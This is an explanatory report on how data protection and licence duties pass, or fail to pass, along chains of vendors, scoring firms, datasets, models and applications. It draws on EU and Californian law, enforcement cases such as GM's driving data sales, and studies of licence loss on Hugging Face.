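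The controller does not have to routinely collect the contracts between its processor and the sub-processors. The EDPB lets it decide case by case whether to read them, for instance after a breach, and expects it to have a process for checking a sample. The processor must provide a copy when the controller asks. Under the European Commission's standard clauses, ready-made terms that many companies use, the processor may first black out business secrets.

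The EDPB concedes that a controller may be unable to judge a sub-processor's guarantees without reading the contract. It also notes that clauses alone cannot show that anyone has put the guarantees into practice. So a controller that never asks for the contracts has not broken the rules by that alone, but it may have trouble proving after a breach that it checked properly.

Much of the software industry disliked the opinion. *All the way down*, by the law firm HSF Kramer, quotes the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, as saying that requiring controllers to know every company in the chain would be "unrealistic" for cloud providers and their customers, and would overburden small businesses without really improving protection. HSF Kramer also reports a legal objection that the GDPR places duties directly on processors, which seemed to mean that a controller would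 not have to answer for every company below it.

Ruth Boardman, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, raised a more practical objection in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She thinks companies could keep such lists current only through online portals that generate them automatically. That would be hard for any controller and probably impossible for small and medium-sized ones, which often rely on online software with long chains of sub-processors.

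The legal objection seems weak, because Article 28(1) allows a controller to use only processors that provide sufficient guarantees, and a sub-processor is also a processor. The list of names can also be produced, since every company knows which vendors it hired. Boardman's point is harder to dismiss, because the operator of a small budgeting app can't compile the list itself and has little power to make a large cloud provider supply one in a usable form. To meet its duty, the operator depends on companies that have much less to lose than it does if one of its customers complains.

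The GDPR lets a processor depart from its instructions when EU or member state law requires it to. Boardman writes that almost all vendors' standard agreements widen this exception to any applicable law, which could include a court order from outside Europe. The EDPB decided that the wider wording does not in itself break the GDPR, but it does not release the processor from the GDPR either. A cloud provider that gave the customer's transactions to a foreign government could therefore comply with its contract and still break European law.

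EDPB opinions do not bind the United Kingdom's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), but the ICO has similar expectations for AI systems. In *Contracts and third parties*, it tells organisations to consider the whole supply chain when deciding who is a controller and who is a processor, and to ensure that every sub-processor has written authorisation and a contract. The contract should state which decisions each company may make. The ICO also expects routine checks for "role creep", in which a company gradually takes on more than its agreed role. Role creep is a serious possibility with an AI vendor, whose product may change several times during one contract.

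### Required terms in California and Colorado

Unlike the GDPR, whose Article 28 does not cover this handoff, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) prescribes a contract when the app's operator sells records to a separate controller, such as the credit-scoring firm. The CCPA classes companies that buy data for their own use as third parties, distinct from service providers and contractors, which work for a business much as processors do.

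California's *Contract Requirements for Service Providers and Contractors*, reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, requires a business's contract with a vendor to name specific purposes. A general reference to "the services under this agreement" is not enough. The contract must forbid the vendor to sell the data or to use it outside its direct relationship with the business. Unless the CCPA expressly permits it, the vendor may not combine the data with personal information from another source, which would matter to any vendor whose business is enrichment. A vendor that subcontracts must bind the subcontractor by a contract with the same required terms.

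Prighter's *Contract Requirements for Third Parties* gives a parallel list for sales of data. The buyer may use the data only for specified purposes and must give it the same level of protection that the CCPA requires of the seller. Colorado's required terms are closer to the European ones, according to *Companies May Be Responsible for the Use of AI*, by the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck.

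| Term | EU processor | Colorado processor | California service provider | California third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | Documented instructions | The controller's instructions | Specific purposes named in the contract | Specific purposes named in the contract |
| Passing data on | Controller's authorisation, then the same duties by contract | Controller's chance to object, then a written contract | A contract with the subcontractor on the required terms | The same level of protection as the CCPA requires of the seller |
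| End of the service | Delete or return, as the controller chooses | Delete or return, as the controller chooses | No keeping data for purposes outside the contract | No use outside the specified purpose |
| Checks | Information and audits | Information that demonstrates compliance | Reasonable steps, such as a test or audit at least every 12 months | Reasonable steps, such as a written declaration from the buyer |

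Colorado also provides that no contract can relieve a controller or processor of the liabilities that its role brings.

In California, a missing contract affects both companies. Under the rules on *Service Providers and Contractors* that Prighter reproduces, a vendor without a compliant contract isn't a service provider, so giving it data may count as a sale, which consumers have a right to refuse. The regulation on *Third Parties* bars a third party without a compliant contract from collecting, using, keeping or selling the data. That ban applies directly to the third party, so it doesn't depend on whether the company that supplied the data is willing to sue.

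A business must also use its contractual rights. California gives a business a defence if, when it disclosed the data, it had no reason to believe the recipient would misuse it. According to the Prighter text, a business that never enforces its contracts or audits its vendors may lose that defence.

CalPrivacy, the California Privacy Protection Agency, lists updated regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026, and American Legal Blogger's *The Paper Trail State Privacy Law Contracting Requirements* (2026) describes them as adding to the existing contract terms. Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck say a contract may now require, for example, that the vendor help with the business's cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. From 1 January 2027, vendors may also have to help with the rules on automated decision-making, meaning technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision.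 A lender that buys a scoring service could need its vendor's help with all of these.

California's regulators have found missing contracts easy to prove. In March 2025 the carmaker Honda agreed to pay $632,500 for several violations of the CCPA. One was that Honda could not produce its contracts with the advertising technology companies that received data about visitors to its websites, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025). The agency did not need to show that any of these companies had misused the data. Fines for how Honda handled consumers' privacy requests made up $382,500 of the total, so the missing contracts account for at most $250,000, and probably less, because the order also covered the design of Honda's cookie settings.

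The retailer Tractor Supply did have contracts, but the agency found that they lacked required terms, including audit rights and limits on use. The NAI's *Lessons Learned from 2025 CalPrivacy Enforcement* explains that the retailer's vendors therefore did not qualify as service providers. In July 2025 the state's Attorney General announced a proposed $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline, then the largest under the CCPA. Kelley Drye's *California AG focuses on contracts, opt-outs, and consumer disclosures in Healthline settlement* (2025) reports that the allegations included missing contract terms, a failure to honour opt-outs and a breach of purpose limitation. Honda and Healthline both settled, so no court ruled in either case on how much a defective contract matters by itself.

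### Loss along the chain

All these regimes rely on each company to pass the terms on. The operator of the budgeting app can demand that the enrichment vendor bind the labelling firm to them. But the operator normally can't sue the AI service for breaking a promise the service made to the labelling firm.

Losses can add up quickly over several handoffs. Suppose, for illustration, that each handoff independently has a 90% chance of passing a clause on intact. The clause would survive two handoffs 81% of the time, three about 73% and four about 66%, so about one four-handoff chain in three would lose it before it reached the cloud provider. If the operator's sample checks caught and repaired half of the failures at every handoff, each handoff would succeed 95% of the time, and the clause would survive all four about 81% of the time. For the clause to survive four handoffs 90% of the time, each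 one would have to succeed more than 97% of the time.

Nobody has good figures for the real rate, and the handoffs are unlikely to be independent. A chain in which every company uses the Commission's standard clauses may lose no clauses, while a vendor with a defective template will drop the same clause for every client. The calculation also covers only the wording of the contracts, not whether vendors comply with them.

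### Vendors that use client data to improve their services

A phrase such as "to provide and improve the services" can undo much of the rest of a contract. The app's operator may think it means the enrichment vendor will correct its errors, while the vendor may take it as permission to train a model on the customers' transactions and sell that model to other clients.

The French regulator, the CNIL, dealt with such a case in December 2025. Mobius Solutions, an Israeli advertising technology company, had run personalised advertising campaigns for the music service Deezer as its processor. It copied data about Deezer's users and used it to improve its own platform. Mobius argued that this was part of performing the contract, because a better platform would also benefit Deezer. The CNIL disagreed, because no clause in the contract authorised that use and Deezer had given no instruction for it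 (*Data breach*, 2025).

An explicit clause would not necessarily have made the practice lawful. A vendor that reuses client data for its own ends becomes a controller for that reuse and takes on a controller's duties. Deezer, or the app's operator in the example, would also have to consider whether sharing data with the vendor for that purpose was compatible with the reason for collecting it.

California is more permissive. A service provider may use a client's data internally to build or improve the services it provides to that client, even if the contract doesn't mention it, as long as it doesn't use the data to perform services for anyone else. In one example in the Prighter text, an email marketing company may study how a client's customers respond to its messages and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use the client's mailing list for another business. The example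 doesn't settle how the rule applies when a vendor trains a model, because the model may retain information from its training data. A vendor could argue that the model is the improved service, and a client could answer that the vendor is now using its customers' records to serve competitors.

The law firm Tucker Ellis considers the rule on training perhaps the most important provision in a contract with an AI vendor. It recommends an express ban on using customer data to train, retrain or improve any model without the customer's explicit and informed consent, because there may be no practical way to remove the data afterwards. Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck similarly says that a vendor may find it difficult or impossible to carry out Colorado's deletion duty on an AI model. It considers a complete ban on vendors' use of AI unrealistic and suggests an addendum that limits vendors to AI uses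 the customer has approved.

Such a ban also has to flow down. If the enrichment vendor agrees not to train on the transactions but the labelling firm's contract with the AI service does not mention training, the operator has little protection at the point where training is most likely. Staff can also bypass the contracts. If an employee of the labelling firm pastes the customer's payments into a chatbot through a personal account, the terms that apply are those the employee accepted on signing up, which nobody else in the chain has negotiated. For this reason Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck advise companies to prohibit AI tools they have not approved.

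### Remedies that arrive too late

Mobius also had to delete Deezer's data when the contract ended, but it kept a copy covering more than 46 million users in a non-production environment, together with data from other clients. Mobius said three employees had made the copy without its knowledge, but the CNIL held the company responsible for their actions.

Deezer reported the breach in November 2022, after its users' data had appeared on the dark web. According to Inside Privacy's *French CNIL Imposes €1M GDPR Fine on Israeli Ad Tech Firm*, Mobius deleted the copy on 1 October 2023, almost three years after the contract ended and eleven months after the regulator learned of the breach. Mobius had not kept the processing records that the GDPR requires, so asking for its paperwork would have told Deezer little. The regulator fined Mobius €1 million, about two cents per user.

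A damages claim might have recovered some of Deezer's costs, but it could not have taken the data back from the people who had downloaded it. The same problem arises when data is sold. In May 2026, General Motors agreed to pay $12.75 million over the sale of location and driving data about hundreds of thousands of Californians. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) calls it the largest CCPA penalty up to that point. Two data brokers had already bought the data by then.

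California's contract terms give a business the right to stop unauthorised use and have the vendor remedy it, for example by documenting that the vendor no longer holds the data of people who asked for deletion. This right is more useful than damages when the business finds out early, but a business that learns of the misuse from the dark web, as Deezer did, can do very little to stop it.

### When a company in the chain fails or is sold

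A flow-down clause may also fail if the company that agreed to enforce it goes out of business. If the enrichment vendor goes bankrupt, the operator may recover almost nothing from it, and the labelling firm may receive no further instructions about the data it still holds. The EDPB gives this as another reason for the list of names, since the controller may have to contact a sub-processor directly when a company in between is insolvent, unreachable or unwilling to help.

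The Commission's standard clauses between controllers and processors also require the processor to give the controller rights under the sub-processor's contract. If the processor becomes insolvent or disappears, the controller can end that contract and tell the sub-processor to erase or return the data. This works only if the clause was in place before then and the controller knows who the sub-processor is.

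If another company buys the whole business that runs the budgeting app, the vendor contracts normally stay in force, but the new owner decides what instructions to give. The enrichment vendor owes its duties to the operator, not to the customers, so it would not break its contract by following an instruction that ignored the old promise never to sell their data. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule would still restrict the new owner, but the promise itself is less secure, especially if the privacy notice reserved the right to transfer data in a merger.

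If the operator goes bankrupt, the insolvency administrator has to raise money for creditors, and customers' transaction data may be among the few valuable assets left. A buyer that acquires only the database becomes a new controller and may have no contract with the old vendors. Those vendors might still hold copies of the data, and the operator that was entitled to demand deletion may no longer exist.

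## What happens to the duties when vendors enrich and score the data?

Enrichment and scoring produce information the customer never supplied. The budgeting app's operator made promises about the transactions it collected, probably without considering the income a vendor would estimate or the credit score another firm would calculate. Under European law the new fields are also personal data, but the duties attached to them can differ from those attached to the transactions.

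### How a vendor appends attributes

The enrichment vendor in the example keeps a reference file, a large database about people built from directories, public records and other companies' data. To find the budgeting customer in it, the vendor needs a match key, a piece of information that both companies hold. An email address or phone number works better than a name and postal address, because people move and "12 Mill Road" may appear elsewhere as "12 Mill Rd".

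The operator sends the vendor a file of keys, ideally without the transactions. The vendor puts this file and its own into the same format, then copies the requested fields across wherever the keys match. If there is no match on email address, it may try the phone number, and then the name and address, accepting near matches. The operator gets back its own customer numbers with an employer and an income beside each, perhaps with a code for how confident the vendor is in the match.

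Some companies hash the keys before sending them, which turns an email address into a fixed string that is hard to reverse. This gives some protection if the file is stolen, but very little against the vendor, which hashes the addresses in its own file in the same way and looks for identical strings. The vendor can identify the customers it matches, so it could not rely on *EDPS v SRB* to treat their records as anonymous.

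Vendors also match some records to the wrong person. Suppose the operator sends 100,000 customer records, the vendor matches 70% of them, and 3% of those matches are wrong. Then 2,100 records will contain another person's income, and the operator will hold information about people who may never have used the app.

After delivery, the vendor may still have the operator's customer list, a log of matches for billing, and details that were new to it, such as a customer's current phone number. It has also learned that the customer uses a budgeting app, which might interest a lender. The vendor is probably a controller for its own reference file but only a processor for the customer list, so copying facts from the list into the reference file would be the kind of reuse the CNIL penalised in the Mobius case.

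### Two sets of duties in one record

The merged record contains payment data from the customer and an income figure from the vendor. The app's promises, including deletion after two years, still apply to the payment data. The income figure comes under the vendor's terms, which might allow the operator to use it internally for twelve months and forbid resale. The vendor obtained its own data under other terms, such as the directory licence that forbids commercial use.

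The operator also takes on the duty of notice in Article 14, so it must tell the customer that it holds data about their employer and income, and where it got that data.

Anyone who uses the whole record must respect both sets of duties. If the vendor's terms expire on 10 April 2027, the operator must delete the income data then, although it may keep the March 2026 rent payment for almost another year. Software can enforce this only if it receives both sets of terms as column tags.

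The duties on the appended fields are probably easier to forget than the duties on the data customers supplied. The operator wrote its own privacy notice, and customers can hold it to that notice. But the terms for the income column are in a purchase agreement that the analysts who query the table may never have read, and customers can't complain about a column they don't know exists. A scoring firm that buys the merged table is even less likely to know which duties apply, since nothing in the rows shows which columns came from the customer.

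California law treats the two kinds of field differently. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), a formal opinion of the state's Attorney General, describes the right to delete as covering information that a business collects from the consumer. On that description, a Californian could make the operator delete the payments but perhaps not the appended income. The GDPR's right to erasure covers personal data from any source.

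### Labelling vendors

A labelling firm usually has to see the data to label it, so the main question is who has access. To mark a payment of €1,200 to a letting agent as rent, a worker needs the amount, the payee and perhaps the payment reference, but not the customer's name. The operator can remove the name column before sending the file. Personal details are harder to remove from the references, where customers type things like "rent Anna and Tom, flat 4". The firm may also send difficult cases to a reviewer or to freelancers working from home, and if any of them open the records from outside the EU, the GDPR's rules on international transfers become relevant.

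Labels can also make data more sensitive. A list of payments to a pharmacy or clinic already suggests something about a person's health, and a column that labels them "medical" makes that information easy to search and sell. Datatilsynet similarly treated the use of Grindr as information about sexual orientation. An operator that orders such a column needs to check whether it now requires explicit consent.

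Who owns the labels depends mainly on the contract, and a careful client has the labelling firm assign ownership to it. Without such a clause, ownership is unclear, because a single label is too slight for copyright and the EU's database right protects investment in collecting data more readily than investment in creating it. A labelling firm that keeps the labels could use them to train its own automatic labeller. Whichever company owns the labels, though, the word "rent" beside an identifiable person's payment is personal data, and the customer can ask for access to it.

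### Work from contractors' previous jobs

Some training material comes from individual workers. OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI have reportedly asked contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relies on a Wired report. OpenAI wanted the files to train and evaluate models that do office work. Contractors were to supply the original request along with the work they produced, to show the context of the task. Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data* lists Word documents, PDFs, presentations, spreadsheets and code repositories, and reports that the company wanted the actual files, not summaries.

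OpenAI says contractors must first remove proprietary and personal information, and it gives them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help. Legal experts quoted in the coverage see a risk to intellectual property because the arrangement relies on contractors to recognise what is confidential.

Suppose a former employee of the budgeting app's operator uploads a presentation about which customers are likely to stop paying. Removing the customers' names solves most of the privacy problem, but the operator's secret may be the method, which takes up the rest of the slides. The employee's duty of confidentiality comes from an employment contract that OpenAI has not signed and probably can't see, and the operator may also owe confidentiality to a bank whose figures it used. Scrubbing the file thoroughly enough to satisfy both duties may leave it of little use as an example of real work.

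A developer that signed nothing can still be liable under EU and US trade secret law if it uses a secret when it knew, or should have known, that the person supplying it was breaking a duty. The instruction to scrub could count in the developer's favour, as a reasonable precaution, or against it, as evidence that it foresaw the problem.

### Does a score inherit the duties on its inputs?

A score is new personal data, so the scoring firm owes a controller's usual duties for it. The app's promises don't automatically apply to the score. If the firm uses the March 2026 rent payment to calculate a credit score in 2027 and the app deletes the payment in 2028, that deletion alone does not require the firm to delete the score.

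Until 2023, credit agencies that only supplied a score could argue that the lender made the decision, so the most demanding rules fell on the lender. Those rules, in Article 22, restrict decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of a loan.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made that argument against a woman whom the Court of Justice of the European Union calls OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to intervene, and she went to court.

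In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally could not, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

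An agency whose scores are decisive therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 22 sets a stricter test for sensitive data, which would matter if the firm fed the customer's pharmacy payments into the score.

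The ruling did not declare SCHUFA's business unlawful. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the conditions. That court already had serious doubts about the national provision that might supply the exception, because the provision regulated the use of scores, not their creation.

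The ruling makes a scoring firm's duties depend partly on how its customers use the score. Suppose the firm in the example sells the same score to two lenders. One automatically rejects everyone who scores below 600, and the other has an employee weigh the score against payslips and savings. The score is probably an automated decision when it goes to the first lender and may not be when it goes to the second. To know its obligations, the firm has to find out how each lender uses the score, although enquiries in a pipeline usually run the other way.

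### What the person can find out

In a second case, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how much a scoring company must explain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. The information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

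The judgment of 27 February 2025 gave her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It also confirmed that personal data a company generates itself falls under Article 14, so producing a score can trigger the duty to inform the person.

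Dun & Bradstreet had refused to say more, citing trade secrecy. The court did not reject that interest, but held that the company must give the allegedly secret information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. CK's victory came late. An Austrian court had ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the company had already done enough.

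The budgeting customer would need this explanation to discover an error made during enrichment. Suppose the customer earns €3,600 a month and pays €1,200 in rent, a third of income. The enrichment vendor estimated the income at €2,400, so the scoring firm calculates that rent takes half and gives a lower score. If the firm tells the customer that a rent share of one third would have passed, the customer can see that the income is wrong and ask for its source. The GDPR then lets the customer have the figure corrected, and each controller that corrects it must normally tell the recipients of the data. The scoring firm should recalculate, since a score based on a false income is hardly accurate, but the lender's refusal will stand unless the customer contests it.

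California also gives people a right to see inferences, though with less explanation. In response to a state legislator's question, Bonta and Lee concluded that the right to know covers inferences a business makes internally, whether from its own data or from outside sources, unless the business can show that an exception applies. Their examples include "homeowner" and "likely voter". WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022) sets out a two-part test. The business must have derived the inference from information that counts as personal under the law, and must use it to create a profile of the consumer.

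If the app's operator infers from a Californian's payments that the person is a "high earner" and adds this label to a profile, it must disclose the label on request, but it doesn't have to reveal how it inferred it if the method is a trade secret. According to National Law Review's *California Attorney General Clarifies Inferences Are Personal Information*, the attorney general's opinion treats trade secrets as completely protected, whereas the European court would have a judge or regulator weigh them against the person's rights. Courts usually respect the attorney general's opinions but don't have to follow them.

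A credit score may be outside the CCPA, which exempts credit reporting that another privacy statute already governs. The table applies the rules to the two fields that vendors added to the customer's record.

| | Appended income, held by the app's operator | Credit score, held by the scoring firm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in the EU | The operator names the source, normally within a month | The firm gives notice, and explains the logic if the score is decisive |
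| The app's promise not to sell | Unclear, if the promise refers only to data the customer provides | Does not bind the firm, which never made it |
| Time limit | The vendor's terms and the operator's purpose | The firm's own purpose |
| Deletion on request in the EU | Yes, if one of the GDPR's grounds applies | Yes, if one of the GDPR's grounds applies |
| Rights in California | Access, but perhaps not deletion | Mainly those in the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act |

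### General Motors and the driving scores

The best-documented American example is General Motors (GM). Its connected-vehicle service, OnStar, can summon an ambulance or give directions. In 2016 GM added Smart Driver, a feature that gave drivers feedback on habits such as hard braking. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that GM told drivers it used this data to help them improve their driving, and stated in its Californian privacy notice that it did not sell information about their behaviour or location.

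GM sold the data to two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which developed driver ratings for car insurers. California says the sales began in 2020 and estimates that GM earned about $20 million from them nationwide. Drivers suing the three companies allege that LexisNexis had already bought data in 2019.

The handoff worked much like the appending described above. In *In re Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia summarised the drivers' allegations, which it had to accept as true at that stage. The drivers alleged that GM sent Verisk each customer's name, home address, vehicle identification number and driving data. Verisk allegedly calculated a "Driving Score", prepared reports for insurers, stored the data in its own exchange and sold licences to that exchange, and GM received a share of the revenue.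 The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* adds that a report typically covered six months of driving events, and that many drivers learned of the tracking only when an insurer raised their premium or cancelled their policy.

The two brokers worked under different terms. According to California, Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations, while LexisNexis received the places where people parked but did not use them for its ratings. GM said the contracts required this difference. The drivers allege that Verisk got location data as well. Since at least 2019, GM's privacy policy had required the company to use data in ways consistent with the context in which it was collected, but GM could not produce a risk assessment for the original decision to sell.

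GM stopped the sales after the *New York Times* reported on them in March 2024. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 13 January 2026, settled the federal case without an admission of wrongdoing. GM may not give driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For the order's twenty-year term, it needs a driver's explicit consent to collect, use or share the data, with some exceptions. It must also delete most of the data it had already retained unless drivers agree to let it keep the data. One exception lets GM use driving data without consent to develop non-marketing products and technology, if it shares only de-identified data outside the company. This exception seems broad enough to cover training a model.

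Trade associations for insurers and data companies asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban, arguing that it would hurt consumers and limit competition in insurance priced on driving. The FTC (2026) replied that drivers who want such a policy can still send their data straight to an insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. Drivers would then at least know who receives it.

The order does much less about the data that had already left GM. GM must ask the recipients to delete it and may not share data with them again until they confirm that they received the request, but they do not have to confirm that they deleted anything. Losing future data is a weak threat to Verisk and LexisNexis, because the five-year ban already cuts them off and GM says it has ended its dealings with both. The order names only GM companies, and the FTC told car dealers worried about their own liability that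 it binds only the companies it names.

The scores have even less protection. The order counts data derived by an algorithm as driving data only if the result is a precise location or a listed item such as hard braking, speeding or late-night driving. A single score that sums up six months of trips is probably neither. The deletion request also covers only what recipients obtained from GM, but Verisk and LexisNexis calculated the scores themselves. The order doesn't require any insurer to reverse a premium increase. The FTC told one commenter that a Supreme Court ruling prevented it from obtaining money for drivers.

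California's settlement, which was subject to court approval when the state announced it in May 2026, has the same limit. GM must request that the two brokers delete the driving data, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *General Motors to Pay $12.75M to Settle California Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2026). Californians were spared higher premiums because state law forbids insurers to set rates from this kind of data, and no insurer ordered a report on a Californian driver.

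Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026) reports that the judge in the drivers' lawsuit let Fair Credit Reporting Act claims against the brokers LexisNexis and Verisk proceed in April. The act covers the brokers because they sold reports on drivers, regardless of what GM had promised its customers. It lets drivers obtain their reports and dispute errors, but they can't use that right to challenge a report that correctly lists every hard stop.

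## Do licence terms survive from dataset to model to application?

Nobody has counted how many deletion or confidentiality clauses get lost between vendors, because the contracts are private, but researchers can count lost licences. Many developers publish datasets and models on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them, and many applications that use those models have public code on GitHub. Most of these have either a licence label or a blank field for one.

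In the largest count, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. When the dataset had a permissive licence, which imposes few conditions, the application also had one in 95.1% of cases. Each class of licence with real restrictions survived in fewer than 7% of cases.

### What the licences require

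Under copyright law, only a work's owner may copy or adapt it without a licence, so a dataset that anyone can download is not necessarily free to use. The Queen's University group sorts licences into classes by what they require. In the examples below, CC stands for Creative Commons, an organisation that writes standard licences for creative works such as text and images.

| Class | Examples | Main condition |
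|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0, BSD-3-Clause | Keep the licence text and copyright notice with any copy |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA, LGPL, MPL | Release adaptations under the same or compatible terms, in some cases with room to combine them with other code |
| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | Release the entire derived work under the same or compatible terms |
| Non-commercial and no-derivatives | CC BY-NC, CC BY-ND | No commercial use, or no modified versions |
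| AI licences | OpenRAIL, Llama Community License | No use for listed purposes, such as surveillance |

There is also a public domain class, for works whose owners have given up their rights, and a class for works with no declared licence.

According to the legal report *Share Alike and ML*, many projects that share knowledge openly rely on share-alike and copyleft clauses to stop others from misappropriating it. AI licences differ in that they restrict how people use a model as well as how they distribute it. They are fairly common among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 61.4% had permissive licences and 17.8% had custom licences with rules on use.

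Suppose a researcher publishes a list of shop names labelled "groceries", "pharmacy" and so on, for non-commercial use only. A developer trains a model on the list to sort bank payments and publishes the model under the MIT licence. The operator of a budgeting app checks the model's licence, sees that it allows commercial use, and installs the model without learning of the researcher's condition.

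### How to reconstruct a chain

No single file records a chain like this. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, pieced chains together from public traces:

1. They collected the descriptions of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face. Some model pages name the datasets the developer trained on, which gives the link from dataset to model.
2. They took about 9,000 popular models and searched GitHub for Python files containing each model's full name, such as "microsoft/codebert-base".
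3. A name can appear in a comment or in unused code, so they parsed each file into a syntax tree, a representation of the program's structure, and checked it against some 11,000 known ways of loading or running a model.
4. They ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, on the application's licence files. ScanCode can find several licences in one application.

The 2026 study began with 294,012 candidate chains built in a similar way. The researchers removed chains in which the model served only as a base for other models, then chains containing a licence name they could not classify. They could classify only 270 of the 765 licence names they found. The rest were mostly custom or ambiguous, but excluding them removed only about 12% of the chains.

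### What disappears, and at which step

Of the remaining chains, 62.3% pass through at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. When the dataset has no declared licence, the model trained on it still has one in 88.8% of chains, so the gap is often invisible further downstream. The researchers call this a form of licence laundering, the removal or replacement of licence duties as people reuse data and models.

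The main example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It is labelled Apache-2.0, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. The model's page lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. A developer who reads only the model's label would assume that the datasets' licensing doesn't matter.

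The top 10% of datasets without a licence account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model has a licence but its training data does not. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has no declared licence, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it have one. A few dataset publishers could therefore clear up much of the uncertainty by licensing their data, but they can license only what they own, and the photographs or texts in a dataset often belong to other people.

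Among the 87,639 chains in which the dataset, model and application all have a declared licence, the researchers found that 37.5% lose at least one class of licence along the way. Most of the loss happens when a developer trains the model. Of all these chains, 23.9% lose a class only at that step, 5.5% only when an application adopts the model, and 8.1% at both steps.

Copyleft licences are most often lost between dataset and model, and AI licences between model and application. Only 0.9% of copyleft licences pass from dataset to model, but 39.0% of those on models pass to the application. AI licences pass from dataset to model in 55.8% of cases, but from model to application in only 4.2%. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has an AI licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that use the model and declare a licence have dropped the AI licence. The researchers attribute the difference to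 application developers having decades of experience with copyleft and tools that check for it, whereas nothing warns them when an AI licence bans surveillance.

Share-alike licences survived from dataset to application in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7%. The Wikipedia dataset has both share-alike and copyleft terms, and 86 of its 4,849 chains preserve both. Some developers may have had no lawful label to choose, because two share-alike licences can each require the result to use only that licence, and a developer who trains on both datasets can't comply with both. The researchers suspect that developers who face terms they can't meet often choose a permissive label or leave the licence out.

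These are percentages of chains, not developers, and one popular model can appear in many chains. With 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. Its three share-alike datasets could account for up to 4,968 of the 15,678 share-alike chains. The 4.7% is therefore a good measure of how many chains lose a share-alike label, but it is a poor guide to how many people decided to drop one.

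The 95.1% figure for permissive licences is also weak evidence of compliance. In the group's 2025 study, 91.1% of application licences in these chains were permissive, so a permissive dataset would usually lead to a permissive application even if nobody had looked at the dataset's licence.

Other researchers have found the same drift among models alone. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines 320,065 cases on Hugging Face in which a developer fine-tuned an existing model. The licence changed in 15% of them, mostly from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive and copyleft ones. Models derived from Google's Gemma, for instance, most often switched to Apache-2.0 or MIT, although Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. Although the 85% that kept the same licence include models that were permissive from the start,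 the result suggests that licences survive better when a developer modifies a model and republishes it on the same site than when a developer builds an application and publishes it elsewhere.

### Permissive labels without the licence

Even permissive licences have conditions. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) in the Queen's University group checked whether anyone could meet them by searching the files of datasets, models and applications labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause for the licence text and a copyright notice.

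| | Number checked | Had the licence text | Had the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

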